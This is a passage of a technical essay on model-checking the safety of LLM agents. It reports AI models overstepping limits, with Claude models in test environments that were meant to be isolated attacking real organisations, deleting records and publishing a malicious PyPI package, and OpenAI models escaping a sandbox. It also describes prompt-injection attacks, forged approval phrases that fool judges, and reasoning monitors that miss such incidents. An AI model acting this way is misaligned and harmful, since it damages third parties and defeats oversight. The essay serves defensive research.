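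Delays can also cause problems. In another example, one rule turns on a curling iron ten minutes after the user arrives, and another turns it off when the user leaves. If the user leaves within ten minutes, the iron turns on in an empty house. A platform can also add delays that aren't in the rules. IFTTT usually takes one or two minutes to detect an event, but sometimes takes as long as 15.

The developers identified nine new types of harmful interaction and reproduced all of them on real devices, using rules they had written for two commercial platforms. They then found 533 violations in 204 groups of apps drawn from a collection of 1,108. Of these violations, 188 were duplicated or conflicting actions, which earlier checkers also look for, and most of the others were new types.

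The 533 violations don't show how common these problems are in real homes, because the developers chose apps for related devices, added random delays of up to 20 minutes, and deliberately connected some devices to the wrong outlet.

A manual check of 30 groups of rules showed that TAPInspector had found 86.4% of the vulnerable rules, and that 88.6% of the rules it reported were vulnerable. Although it was designed to cover physical effects, it missed 11 vulnerable rules, seven of them because its model included an air conditioner's effect on temperature but not on humidity.

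### A note that outlives its labels

One call can affect a later one through storage. Suppose the support agent can save a note, which its software adds to the agent's context at the start of every later session. The company starts a new session for each ticket and resets the labels U and P so they don't build up. It also blocks reply whenever P is true. P covers only other customers' records, so the agent can still answer questions about the ticket author's own order.

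The person building the finite model assumes that save_note has no effect on security, because the note stays inside the company. The model omits share_folder, which is irrelevant here, and has four reachable states, one for each combination of U and P. L is false in all of them, so AG ¬L passes the check.

An extended model has one more variable, N, which becomes true when the agent saves a note while P is true. A new session resets U and P but not N. A reply that gets past the block sets L if both U and N are true, because the agent may be giving private data from the note to a stranger.

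| Step | Facts that are true afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | None |
| read_record | P |
| save_note | P and N |
| New session | N |
| read_ticket | U and N |
| reply | U, N and L |

The model now has 12 reachable states, and this is the shortest path to a leak. P is false again, so the block doesn't stop the reply. The first session doesn't have to involve an attacker. A staff member could ask the agent to look up Dana's unpaid bill and make a note of it, and the next day a stranger could submit a ticket to ask what the agent knows about Dana.

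Privilege escalation can happen in the same way. A stranger could write a ticket that persuades the agent to save an instruction in the note. In the next session U is false, so a guard that checks U would let the agent follow the instruction and share a folder.

The simplest way to fix the leak is to set P at the start of any session where N is true. The policy then holds, but after one private note the agent can never reply to anyone again. It would be better to keep a separate note for each customer, load only the ticket author's note, and label each note with the records it draws on.

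Conflux, the permission system described earlier, has a more general rule. According to Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, anything an agent writes inherits every principal that influenced the run. Loading the note would add the stranger to the run's principals again, and Conflux would refuse to share the folder. This works only if the record of the note's authors is accurate. Conflux's theorem covers only actions such as sharing a folder, not messages, so it wouldn't rule out the leak through reply.

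A company can find such channels by listing every place a tool can write to and everything that can read from that place. The list has to include readers outside the agent's own tools, such as the IFTTT rule that makes a payment when a matching event appears in the calendar.

### Tools that do more than they declare

A tool may also have effects that its users don't know about. *Unsafe by Flow* describes a text-editing MCP server with a "view" command. If the user gives "view" a directory instead of a file, the server inserts the directory's path into a shell command and runs it. The server checks only that the path is absolute, so an attacker can include other commands in the path.

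A model based on the tool's description might record only that "view" reads files. An accurate model would have to assign "view" every effect the server's account can cause, which could include deleting files or sending data out.

In another case from the study, a server retrieves security reports from a public website and runs part of the response as code. Someone who controlled the website's data could run commands on the server. The agent's call would look ordinary, because the harmful text arrives in the website's response and not in the call's arguments.

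The researchers analysed 15,452 servers and confirmed 118 unsafe paths in 87 of them. Of these paths, 111 allowed code execution. About 0.6% of the servers had a confirmed path, but the true share with unsafe paths is probably higher, because the researchers reviewed only the highest-risk results by hand and applied strict criteria before reporting a vulnerability. Their analyser found 30 of 32 publicly known vulnerabilities, while the four other tools they tried each found between one and 11.

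*Unsafe by Flow* assumes that server developers aren't malicious, so it covers mistakes but not all the ways someone could deliberately hide an effect. It also excludes authentication and authorisation errors unless they appear as unsafe data flows.

#### Reading the code and running it

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares two ways of finding what a server can do. The static analysis searches the server's code and tool descriptions for signs of risky operations, such as writing files or running commands. The dynamic analysis runs the server in an isolated container, sends it malicious inputs, and records the commands it runs, the files it opens and the network connections it makes.

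They tried both on a public collection of nine deliberately vulnerable servers.

| Servers | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by dynamic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| JavaScript | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The static analysis couldn't parse JavaScript, so it gave all seven JavaScript servers a risk score of zero, which someone could mistake for a clean result. A company should instead record these servers' effects as unknown in its finite model.

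The perfect result for dynamic analysis is only limited evidence that the monitor works. Five of the JavaScript servers got the same risk score, although their problems ranged from outdated packages to hidden instructions. The monitor may have been detecting behaviour they all shared rather than each server's particular defect. The experiment included no harmless servers, so it can't show whether the monitor would have flagged those too.

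Running a server also reveals only the effects that the test inputs trigger. A tool that behaves differently after an update or for one customer's account could pass the test and still make the finite model wrong.

### A gateway that holds back messages

An attacker can also influence an agent without calling a tool or writing any text. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe this as a case where Conflux's record of influence is incomplete and its theorem doesn't apply.

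Suppose staff contact the support agent through a message gateway that an attacker controls. Ava asks the agent to share the pricing folder with a contractor. Ben then writes that the company has cancelled the contract. The gateway delivers Ava's message but not Ben's, and the agent shares the folder. Conflux allows this because the record names only Ava, who has permission.

A model in which every message arrives would miss this attack. To include it, the model needs a principal for whoever controls the gateway and a step in which the gateway drops a message.

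Recording the gateway, however, would make Conflux refuse any action that the gateway's operator had no permission to take, because every message passes through the gateway. A company that used an outside e-mail provider would have to give the provider permission to share the company's folders, or stop the agent from acting on e-mail. Most companies would probably declare the gateway trustworthy instead, and the attack would again be missing from the model.

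Numbering the messages would let the agent's software notice a gap and wait, but the software still couldn't detect that the latest message was missing.

### A test environment connected to the internet

Several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The first public account was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, disclosed a fourth incident and revised Anthropic's earlier explanation.

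An outside partner had built all the tests. In each one, the model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a secret from it. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

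Anthropic doesn't mention a formal model of these tests, but a finite model based on the description of the tests would have contained the same mistake. It would have had no step from the exercise to an outside computer, so the policy "the agent never reaches a real organisation's systems" would have held in the finite model whatever the language model did.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. When the researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed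 that it was part of the exercise.

More accurate prompts might therefore not have prevented every attack, but Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, with the connection closed.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A checker needs a description of the environment that doesn't come from the agent. In this case, a program could have checked for internet access before the agent started by trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment.

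A simple connection test can show that the normal route out of an isolated environment is closed and still miss a route that only a skilled attacker would find. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

### Checking again as conditions change

SafeChain predicts the range of each sensor's readings for only a short period. When the period ends, or as soon as a reading falls outside its range, SafeChain makes new predictions and checks the rules again. The range for a car's location can be narrow because a car can't travel far in a short time. An occupancy sensor can change at any moment, so SafeChain considers all its possible values.

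Hsu and colleagues suggest re-checking about once a second, which is roughly the longest a check takes in their implementation. In the heater example, the predicted temperature range would rise as the room warmed, and would include 24 degrees before the room reached it. The checker would then find that the window could open. SafeChain could warn the owner before the window opened, although its model would still omit the heater's effect.

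This works because the temperature changes gradually and SafeChain can measure it. An agent's actions often cause harm without a gradual change to measure first. For example, a reply can disclose a customer's record in one call, and checking again a second later can't undo the disclosure.

Each new check also starts from the state the system has recorded. In the second session of the note example, that record has P as false and doesn't include N, so the checker will give the same wrong answer however often it runs.

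Re-checking is more useful for changes the company can observe, such as a server adding a tool or customers gaining the ability to edit their own records. The company could run the check at the start of each session and again whenever the list of tools changed, but it would still have to find out what any new tool does.

### Allowing only calls that the model covers

Another response is to block any call that the agent's model or policy doesn't allow. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each call before it runs.

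Agent-C lets developers write policies about the order of tool calls and the data they involve. For example, a shop's agent may look up an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C keeps a list of the calls so far, with their inputs, their results and relevant facts from the shop's database. When the language model proposes another call, Agent-C uses a logic solver to check whether adding it to the list would break a policy.

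If Agent-C finds a call unacceptable, the call doesn't run and the language model has to generate a different one. With open-weight models, Agent-C can step in while the model is still writing the call and have it replace a single argument. Companies that offer closed models don't reveal enough about how the model chooses each word, so Agent-C has to request a whole new call. It keeps trying until it gets an acceptable call or reaches its limit on attempts.

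Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

| Language model | Measure | Without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Followed the policies | 77.4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Completed the task | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | Followed the policies | 83.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | Completed the task | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Agent-C also prevented all harm when simulated customers tried to make the agent break the rules. Its design guarantees this compliance, but the task completion results show that an agent can often still finish its work after a call is blocked by finding an acceptable alternative. However, a task counted as complete only if the agent had followed the policies, so an unprotected agent got no credit for finishing a task by breaking a rule.

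The guarantee also depends on how the developers write each policy. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' formal condition accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that the card belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, an attacker could send a refund to someone else's card without violating the formal policy.

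Buckley and Schroeder de Witt mention a related system, Agenra, which combines a policy language with a mechanised enforcement core. "Mechanised" usually means that the developers verified the core with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Verification reduces the risk that the software applies a policy incorrectly, but it doesn't show that the policy covers every danger or that an approved tool has only its declared effects.

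Blocking unexpected calls is therefore a good defence against a missing call, but not against a missing effect.

| What the model leaves out | Would re-checking help? | Would blocking unapproved calls help? |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that a server added later | Yes, if someone describes the tool correctly | Yes |
| Private data in a saved note | Only after someone adds N | Only if the policy covers the note |
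| A shell command inside a file viewer | No | No, if the agent may use the viewer |
| A message that the gateway held back | No | No |
| An open internet connection | Only if something tests the connection | No, if the agent may run network commands |

Agent-C could prevent the leak through the note if it kept its list of calls across sessions, or if its policy checked whether the note contained private data. But someone would first have to realise that the note could leak it. After approving a call to the file viewer, neither Agent-C nor Agenra can stop the viewer from running a hidden command, because the command runs inside the server.

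The company can prevent some of these effects at a lower level. *Unsafe by Flow* recommends running servers in isolation, limiting which files they can open and controlling their network connections. A file viewer with no network access can't send data out directly, even if its code contains a hidden command. The company doesn't have to discover everything the tool might do, because the restriction ensures that part of the finite model is accurate. It still has to test the restriction, as the open connection in Anthropic's tests shows. Isolation can't stop the gateway attack, because the harm there comes from a message that never arrives.

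## Text, objects and code that exceed a finite model

Adding one variable would fix the support agent's model that left out the saved note, but some parts of an agent's surroundings need more than that. A ticket can contain any text, an agent may be able to keep creating accounts, and a program it runs can be as complicated as any other software. No fixed list of facts describes all this exactly, so a finite model has to simplify it. Some simplifications only cause false alarms, but others cause the checker to miss real attacks.

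### Text that can say anything

Grouping temperature readings loses nothing in SafeChain's house, because the rules compare each reading with only three thresholds. Text has no such thresholds. "Share the folder with Dana" and "Don't share the folder with Dana" differ by one word, and an agent may respond to them with different calls. Even with a limit of 100 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible tickets, and nobody knows how to group them so that all the tickets in a group always lead a language model to the same call.

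This is unnecessary when the proposer is untrusted, because the finite model can put every ticket into one group and allow any call after any ticket. As before, doing so causes more false alarms.

This covers what the agent does after reading a text, but not harm that comes from the meaning of a text it writes. A policy can refer to a message only through facts that someone has defined, just as the archive example needed a record of which copies remained.

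Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, separates the facts that ordinary software can establish from those that require judgement. Ray's example is an assistant that sends e-mail and makes payments under three policies:

- It must not e-mail personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- It must not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in one day.
- It must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

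Software can check the second and third policies exactly from a record of the calls. The first depends on whether a message contains personal information, which only a fallible judge, such as another language model, can decide.

Ray tested 23 automated judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals. When Ray set the judges' thresholds to miss at most 5% of the attacks, every judge blocked everything, partly because half of 35 attacks is too small a sample to support such a low limit. With a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. Ray also added a short phrase to the judges' input claiming that an administrator had given approval. In that test, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges.

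A finite model could include the fact "this message contains personal information", but the result of the check would be only as reliable as whatever judges whether the fact is true. It would be safer to assume the fact is true unless ordinary software can rule it out, for example because the message comes from a fixed template with no customer data.

Having a language model write the formal policies doesn't remove the need for human judgement either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which language models translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Many of the others were still valid formulas, so a checker would have accepted them even though they didn't match the descriptions.

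#### Running totals

Numbers can also exceed a finite model. Suppose the support agent can issue refunds, and each customer may receive at most $500 in total. The number of customers has no limit, so an exact model would need an unlimited number of running totals.

Ray proves that a checker can handle policies of this kind while tracking much less. One customer's refunds don't affect another's total, so the checker can follow a single customer who stands for all of them. It can also stop counting once the total passes $500. If refunds are in whole dollars, the checker needs only 502 values for the total, which are 0 to 500 and "over the limit".

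This works because the totals never decrease and the policy compares each one with a fixed amount. A policy that a customer's refunds must never exceed their purchases compares two totals, so Ray's method doesn't cover it, although someone might still find a proof for it. Ray also shows that the general question becomes undecidable if policies can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is zero, because two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. This means that no program can answer the question correctly in every case.

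### New accounts and permissions

An agent that can create accounts, files or other agents also adds to the things that permissions apply to. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represent permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Subjects count as objects too, because one program can have rights over another.

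A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command first tests whether certain rights are present, then carries out a series of basic operations. Each operation adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command creates a file and makes its creator the owner, and another lets an owner give someone else the right to read a file.

A right leaks when a command adds it to a table cell that didn't contain it. Many leaks are intentional, as when a user shares a file, so a useful test leaves out the trusted people who could share the right but won't. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can leak a given right from a given starting table. Harrison and colleagues proved that this is undecidable in general.

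#### Why no program can always find the answer

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. Its instructions specify what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. No program can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

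Harrison and colleagues show that a permission system can simulate any Turing machine. Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's subject has to itself. The machine's internal state becomes another such right, held by the subject for the cell that the head is reading. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command in the permission system.

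Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z, and the head is on the second cell in state q. The instruction is to replace X with Y, move left and enter state p. The corresponding command changes the rights as follows.

| Subject | Rights to itself before | Rights to itself after |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | W, p |
| s2 | X, q | Y |
| s3 | Y | Y |
| s4 | Z, end | Z, end |

The right called "end" marks the last cell used so far. If the head moves past it, the command creates a new subject, so the table can grow with the tape. The machine's final state is also a right, and it leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that could always answer the safety question could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

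A model checker can still be useful here, because a breadth-first search will eventually find a leak if one exists. If there isn't one, the search may continue forever, since each new account leads to new states, and the owner can't tell whether a running search is about to find a leak. Harrison and colleagues also stress that their theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. It means researchers have to look for restricted cases.

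#### Restrictions that help

| Restriction | Can a program always decide? | Closest kind of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Commands never delete anything | No | An agent that can create and share but not revoke |
| Commands never create anything | Yes, but it may take exponential time | The support agent, with fixed accounts and folders |
| Each command performs one operation | Yes | Few real agents |
| Only the take-grant rules apply | Yes, in linear time | Agents that can pass rights freely to one another |
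| Creation follows a hierarchy of types | Yes, for a large class of systems | A coordinator that creates workers |
| Agents can't change permissions | Yes | An agent that drafts changes for a person to approve |

The first row is surprising. The support agent's four-fact model was easy to check because its facts never became false again, but that isn't enough to make checking decidable once an agent can create objects. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Safety Analysis in HRU*, list the case without deletion as undecidable.

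If nothing new can be created, the table has a fixed size and the model is finite, though it can still be very large. Five accounts, ten folders and three rights give 150 yes-or-no facts, and therefore about 10⁴⁵ possible tables. Harrison and colleagues point out that every real system limits the number of objects, which makes the safety question decidable but not easy.

The third case rules out any command that both creates an object and gives someone rights to it. Creating extra objects then can't help cause a leak, and the checker has to consider at most one new subject. Harrison and colleagues call such systems "not terribly realistic", and most agents don't fit this case. For example, a single tool call can create an account and return a working password for it.

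Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the original proof for this case. The error was the assumption that deletions can't help cause a leak, but by the 1976 definition, deleting a right and adding it again is a leak. They corrected the proof, and the result stands. They also confirmed that the general question is undecidable under several other definitions of safety.

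#### Agents that create other agents

The take-grant model allows unlimited creation but fixes the rules for changing permissions. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a graph with an arrow for each right. A subject with the "take" right to another can take rights from it, and a subject with the "grant" right can give it rights. A subject can also remove rights, or create something new and hold any rights over it.

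Suppose a coordinator agent can grant rights to a worker agent but can't take any from it. The worker can read a salary folder, and the coordinator can't. The coordinator can still get access in four steps:

1. The coordinator creates a store for access rights, with permission to take from it and grant to it.
2. It gives the worker permission to put rights in the store.
3. The worker puts its right to the salary folder in the store.
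4. The coordinator takes that right.

If everything in the graph is a subject, such a transfer is possible exactly when some subject has the right and a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing either way, connects that subject to the recipient. Creating new objects doesn't connect separate groups, so the checker only needs to examine the initial graph. Linear-time tests also exist for graphs that contain passive objects such as files.

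The test assumes that every subject cooperates, which suits agents if an attacker's text could reach all of them. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must cooperate. But the fixed rules can't express a condition such as "only with a manager's approval", so the checker would have to ignore it and would report some transfers that the real system prevents.

Sandhu's *The Schematic Protection Model* (1988) allows more varied policies. Every subject has a permanent type, and a fixed scheme determines which types may create which others. The main condition for tractable analysis is that types can't create one another in a cycle, though a type may create more of its own type. For example, coordinators could create workers, and workers could create more workers, but workers couldn't create coordinators.

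This is the closest match for agents that delegate. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an orchestrator that assigns subtasks to other agents, which may delegate further. A company could meet Sandhu's condition by allowing agents to delegate only to their own level or a lower one. Software that lets any worker start a new coordinator would violate the condition.

Another approach is to stop agents from changing permissions at all. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) proposes this for systems in which companies exchange data under formal agreements. An agent may draft a policy, but the policy takes effect only after a person approves it, and no agent can produce the approval. No sequence of agent actions can then change the published permissions, so the safety question is simple to answer.

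The agent can still influence the person who approves the draft. Lee and Lee made 90 small edits to an example agreement, and 75 of them changed what it permitted or required. Six of those 75 only reclassified a data field without changing the policy's text, and a program that compared versions of the policy flagged none of them. The support agent could draft a new sharing rule in the same way. A finite model that treated the approver as reliable would miss any harm the approver overlooked.

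### Code and tools added during a run

An agent that can run code is as hard to check as a Turing machine, because the code can be any program. *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) argues that a loop of language model, memory and tools can itself perform any computation. Predicting whether an agent will take a certain action is therefore as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop, and the paper concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance.

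That conclusion is too strong, because the argument concerns what a particular agent will do, while a reachability check covers what any agent could do with the available tools. If no allowed call can send data outside the company, we don't need to predict the agent's behaviour to know that it can't use those calls to do so.

A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running programs, applies the same idea to code. The program may have unlimited internal states, but the finite model needs to include only the effects the program can have outside the sandbox. Suppose the support agent gets a run_code tool whose sandbox has no network connection, no access to the company's systems and no storage that survives the call. Only the output leaves the sandbox, and it goes back to the agent. That output can be no more private or untrusted than what the agent has already read, so the tool adds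 no states to the model.

If run_code had an open network connection, it would set L whenever U and P are true, just as reply does. A guard on reply alone would then leave another route open, in which the agent calls read_ticket, read_record and run_code. If the sandbox keeps files between sessions, the model also needs a variable for those files, like N for the saved note.

The safety theorem in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* requires every operation that needs protection to pass through the check, and the simplified state to include everything relevant to the decision. Both conditions also apply to a sandbox.

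The breakout that OpenAI disclosed in July shows how the first condition can fail. According to Lee and Lee, the agents had no direct internet access but could use a package mirror, a server that supplies copies of published software. They used the mirror to communicate with one another, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it and in another company's systems, and used exposed credentials to reach that company's live infrastructure. A finite model that described the mirror only as a source of software would have contained none of these steps. Limiting the services a sandbox can reach makes it easier to list their effects correctly.

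#### Resources the agent obtains for itself

Tools can also change while an agent works. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may find a resource or choose a different tool only after seeing intermediate results. If a new tool behaves like one already in the finite model, it adds steps but no states. Somebody has to establish that the two tools behave alike before the agent uses the new one.

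In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a procedure for authorizing new accounts, credentials, computers and agents. In their example, an agent may spend up to $20 on one isolated, read-only computer, but the provider delivers one with an administrator's credentials and access to outside networks. A check of the purchase would find nothing wrong, because the price, the order and the receipt are all correct.

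Their system therefore checks the result as well as the request:

1. A broker, which is software outside the agent, puts the new resource in quarantine.
2. The broker finds out from the provider what the resource can do. It assumes the worst about anything unclear, or rejects the resource.
3. It checks whether adding the resource would break a policy on everything the agent holds. For example, the agent may be allowed to read sensitive data or to publish outside the company, but not both.
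4. If the resource passes, the agent gets a handle that works only through the broker, and the broker checks every later use.

A policy can also limit the agent to one active worker, even if the workers are free and the agent registers them under four names. This limit keeps the number of resources finite, which model checking requires.

Zhu and Wang acknowledge that the general problem is undecidable, so they cover only registered kinds of resource whose effects all pass through the broker. Installing an ordinary tool is outside their scope unless it creates something like an account or a credential. In tests, the rules allowed all 20 acceptable sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In 18 more cases, which involved starting isolated programs, both acceptable cases succeeded and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorised program. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases themselves,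 so the tests show that the software follows its rules but not how it would handle an unfamiliar provider.

Removing a resource may not undo its effects. For example, refunding a purchase can leave the credentials that came with it active. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* adds that a sub-agent can keep working after its parent changes the plan, and that a saved result can remain available after the agent loses access to the source. A finite model that marks a permission as gone must therefore also record the effects that remain from when the agent had it.

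### A risk limit based on logs

The approaches so far treat a step as either possible or impossible. Baheri and Wei, who reduced a file-system agent's transcript to four yes-or-no facts, also estimate how likely each step is. Their filter sits between the agent and its tools and limits the probability of harm within a fixed number of calls.

Engineers first choose which facts to track and sort the possible calls into a finite number of types. One type stops the task and hands it to a person. For each combination of facts, called a state, the filter lists the permitted calls, which always include stopping.

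Suppose for now that the effects of each call are known exactly. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that call a leads from state s to state s′, and let Vₖ(s) be the highest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within k more calls. Once harm has occurred, V is 1, and after a safe stop it is 0. In every other state, V₀ is 0 and

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′).

The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the permitted calls. The calculation again treats the agent as an untrusted proposer, assuming that it always makes the most dangerous permitted call. If that call has a 1% chance of causing harm and otherwise changes nothing, the risk is 1% after one call and about 18% after 20.

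#### Allowing for uncertainty in the logs

The real probabilities are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and calculate how far off each estimate could be. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and call, each with two possible outcomes and 4,000 records. With 95% confidence across all the combinations, each true probability is within about three percentage points of its estimate. The method uses the most dangerous probabilities within that margin. If a combination has too few records, the method allows for every outcome the engineers have listed.

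A program then starts with a filter that permits every call and removes calls until the calculated risk is within a chosen limit. It can always reach the limit, because removing every call leaves an agent that can only stop, which is safe but useless.

The resulting limit applies to any controller behind the filter, whether it is a language model, an ordinary program or an attacker. A company could replace the language model without repeating the calculation, as long as the tools and their permissions stayed the same.

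#### When the facts leave out part of the history

The calculation assumes that what happens next depends only on the current facts and the next call. This is false if two histories produce the same facts but make the same call behave differently. Baheri and Wei limit this difference with a number η (eta). For any two histories with the same facts, the absolute differences between the probabilities of each possible next state add up to at most η.

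Over T calls, the missing history can add at most Tη/2 to the calculated risk. With T = 20 and η = 0.01, this is

20 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.1.

A computed risk of 5% would therefore become 15%. With η = 0.1, the extra term would be 1, so the result would not rule out anything.

A missing fact can make η much larger. Suppose a model of the archive example records whether the patent application is lost but not whether an archived copy exists. Deleting the original is harmless in a history where a copy exists but destroys the application in one where there is no copy. η is then 2, its highest possible value, and the extra term reaches 1 after a single call. If the model doesn't record the loss at all, even a correct calculation will bound the probability of some other harm.

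#### What the experiments found

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid where they knew the true probabilities. They created 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a new filter from each set. The true risk never exceeded the calculated limit. One filter had a calculated limit of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. That filter blocked about half of the combinations of position and move.

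The second environment was a simulated file system in which the agent had to make an authorised change after getting confirmation. The filter, built from the logs of a scripted agent, was used with that agent and with three small language models, each at two randomness settings. Each of these seven controllers ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and e-mail them out.

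None of the 1,050 episodes with the filter had an unsafe outcome. The table shows four of the controllers, with the language models at the less random setting.

| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Task completed without filter | Task completed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
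| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

Without the filter, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacks. The filter blocked the injected deletion every time, and the model completed as many tasks as before. The 3B model did better with the filter because it often tried to change permissions before getting confirmation, and it requested confirmation after the filter blocked that call.

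Such gains may not carry over to harder tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of customer service agents in which a defence blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Baheri and Wei's filter looks several calls ahead, which should help, but they tested it on only one task with six types of call.

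Zero failures in 150 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to 2% for any one controller. The mathematical result is stronger evidence than the episodes, because it covers controllers that nobody tested, but it depends on four assumptions:

- The facts capture all the relevant history.
- Harm is permanent, and the facts record it.
- Stopping is always possible and safe.
- A call has the same effects whichever controller makes it.

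The result also fails if the engineers leave harm off their list of possible outcomes, because the method then gives harm a probability of zero, even when there are very few records.

Baheri and Wei tested the first assumption by checking whether the previous state helped to predict the next one. In the file system, it made no detectable difference in any of the 15 combinations they could test. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test found a problem in four of seven. The test can show that a fact is missing, but passing it doesn't show that none are, because it covers only situations in the logs and only one step of history.

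An attacker could also make a fact true in the model when the condition it represents is false. The file-system agent is allowed to write to the protected directory once it has confirmation. If someone learned to forge confirmations, the model would treat a change as confirmed when nobody had approved it, and the filter would permit the change. Better estimates from the old logs wouldn't reveal this attack, because those logs contain no forged confirmations.

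The probabilities would add little for the support agent, because each of its calls has a fixed effect in the model and the worst-case risk is therefore always 0 or 1. Once the agent has read both a ticket and a private record, a reply is a certain leak in the model, and the filter would have to block it just as an ordinary guard would. Logs help more when a tool's effect varies, as in the simulated file system, where 12% of calls misfired.
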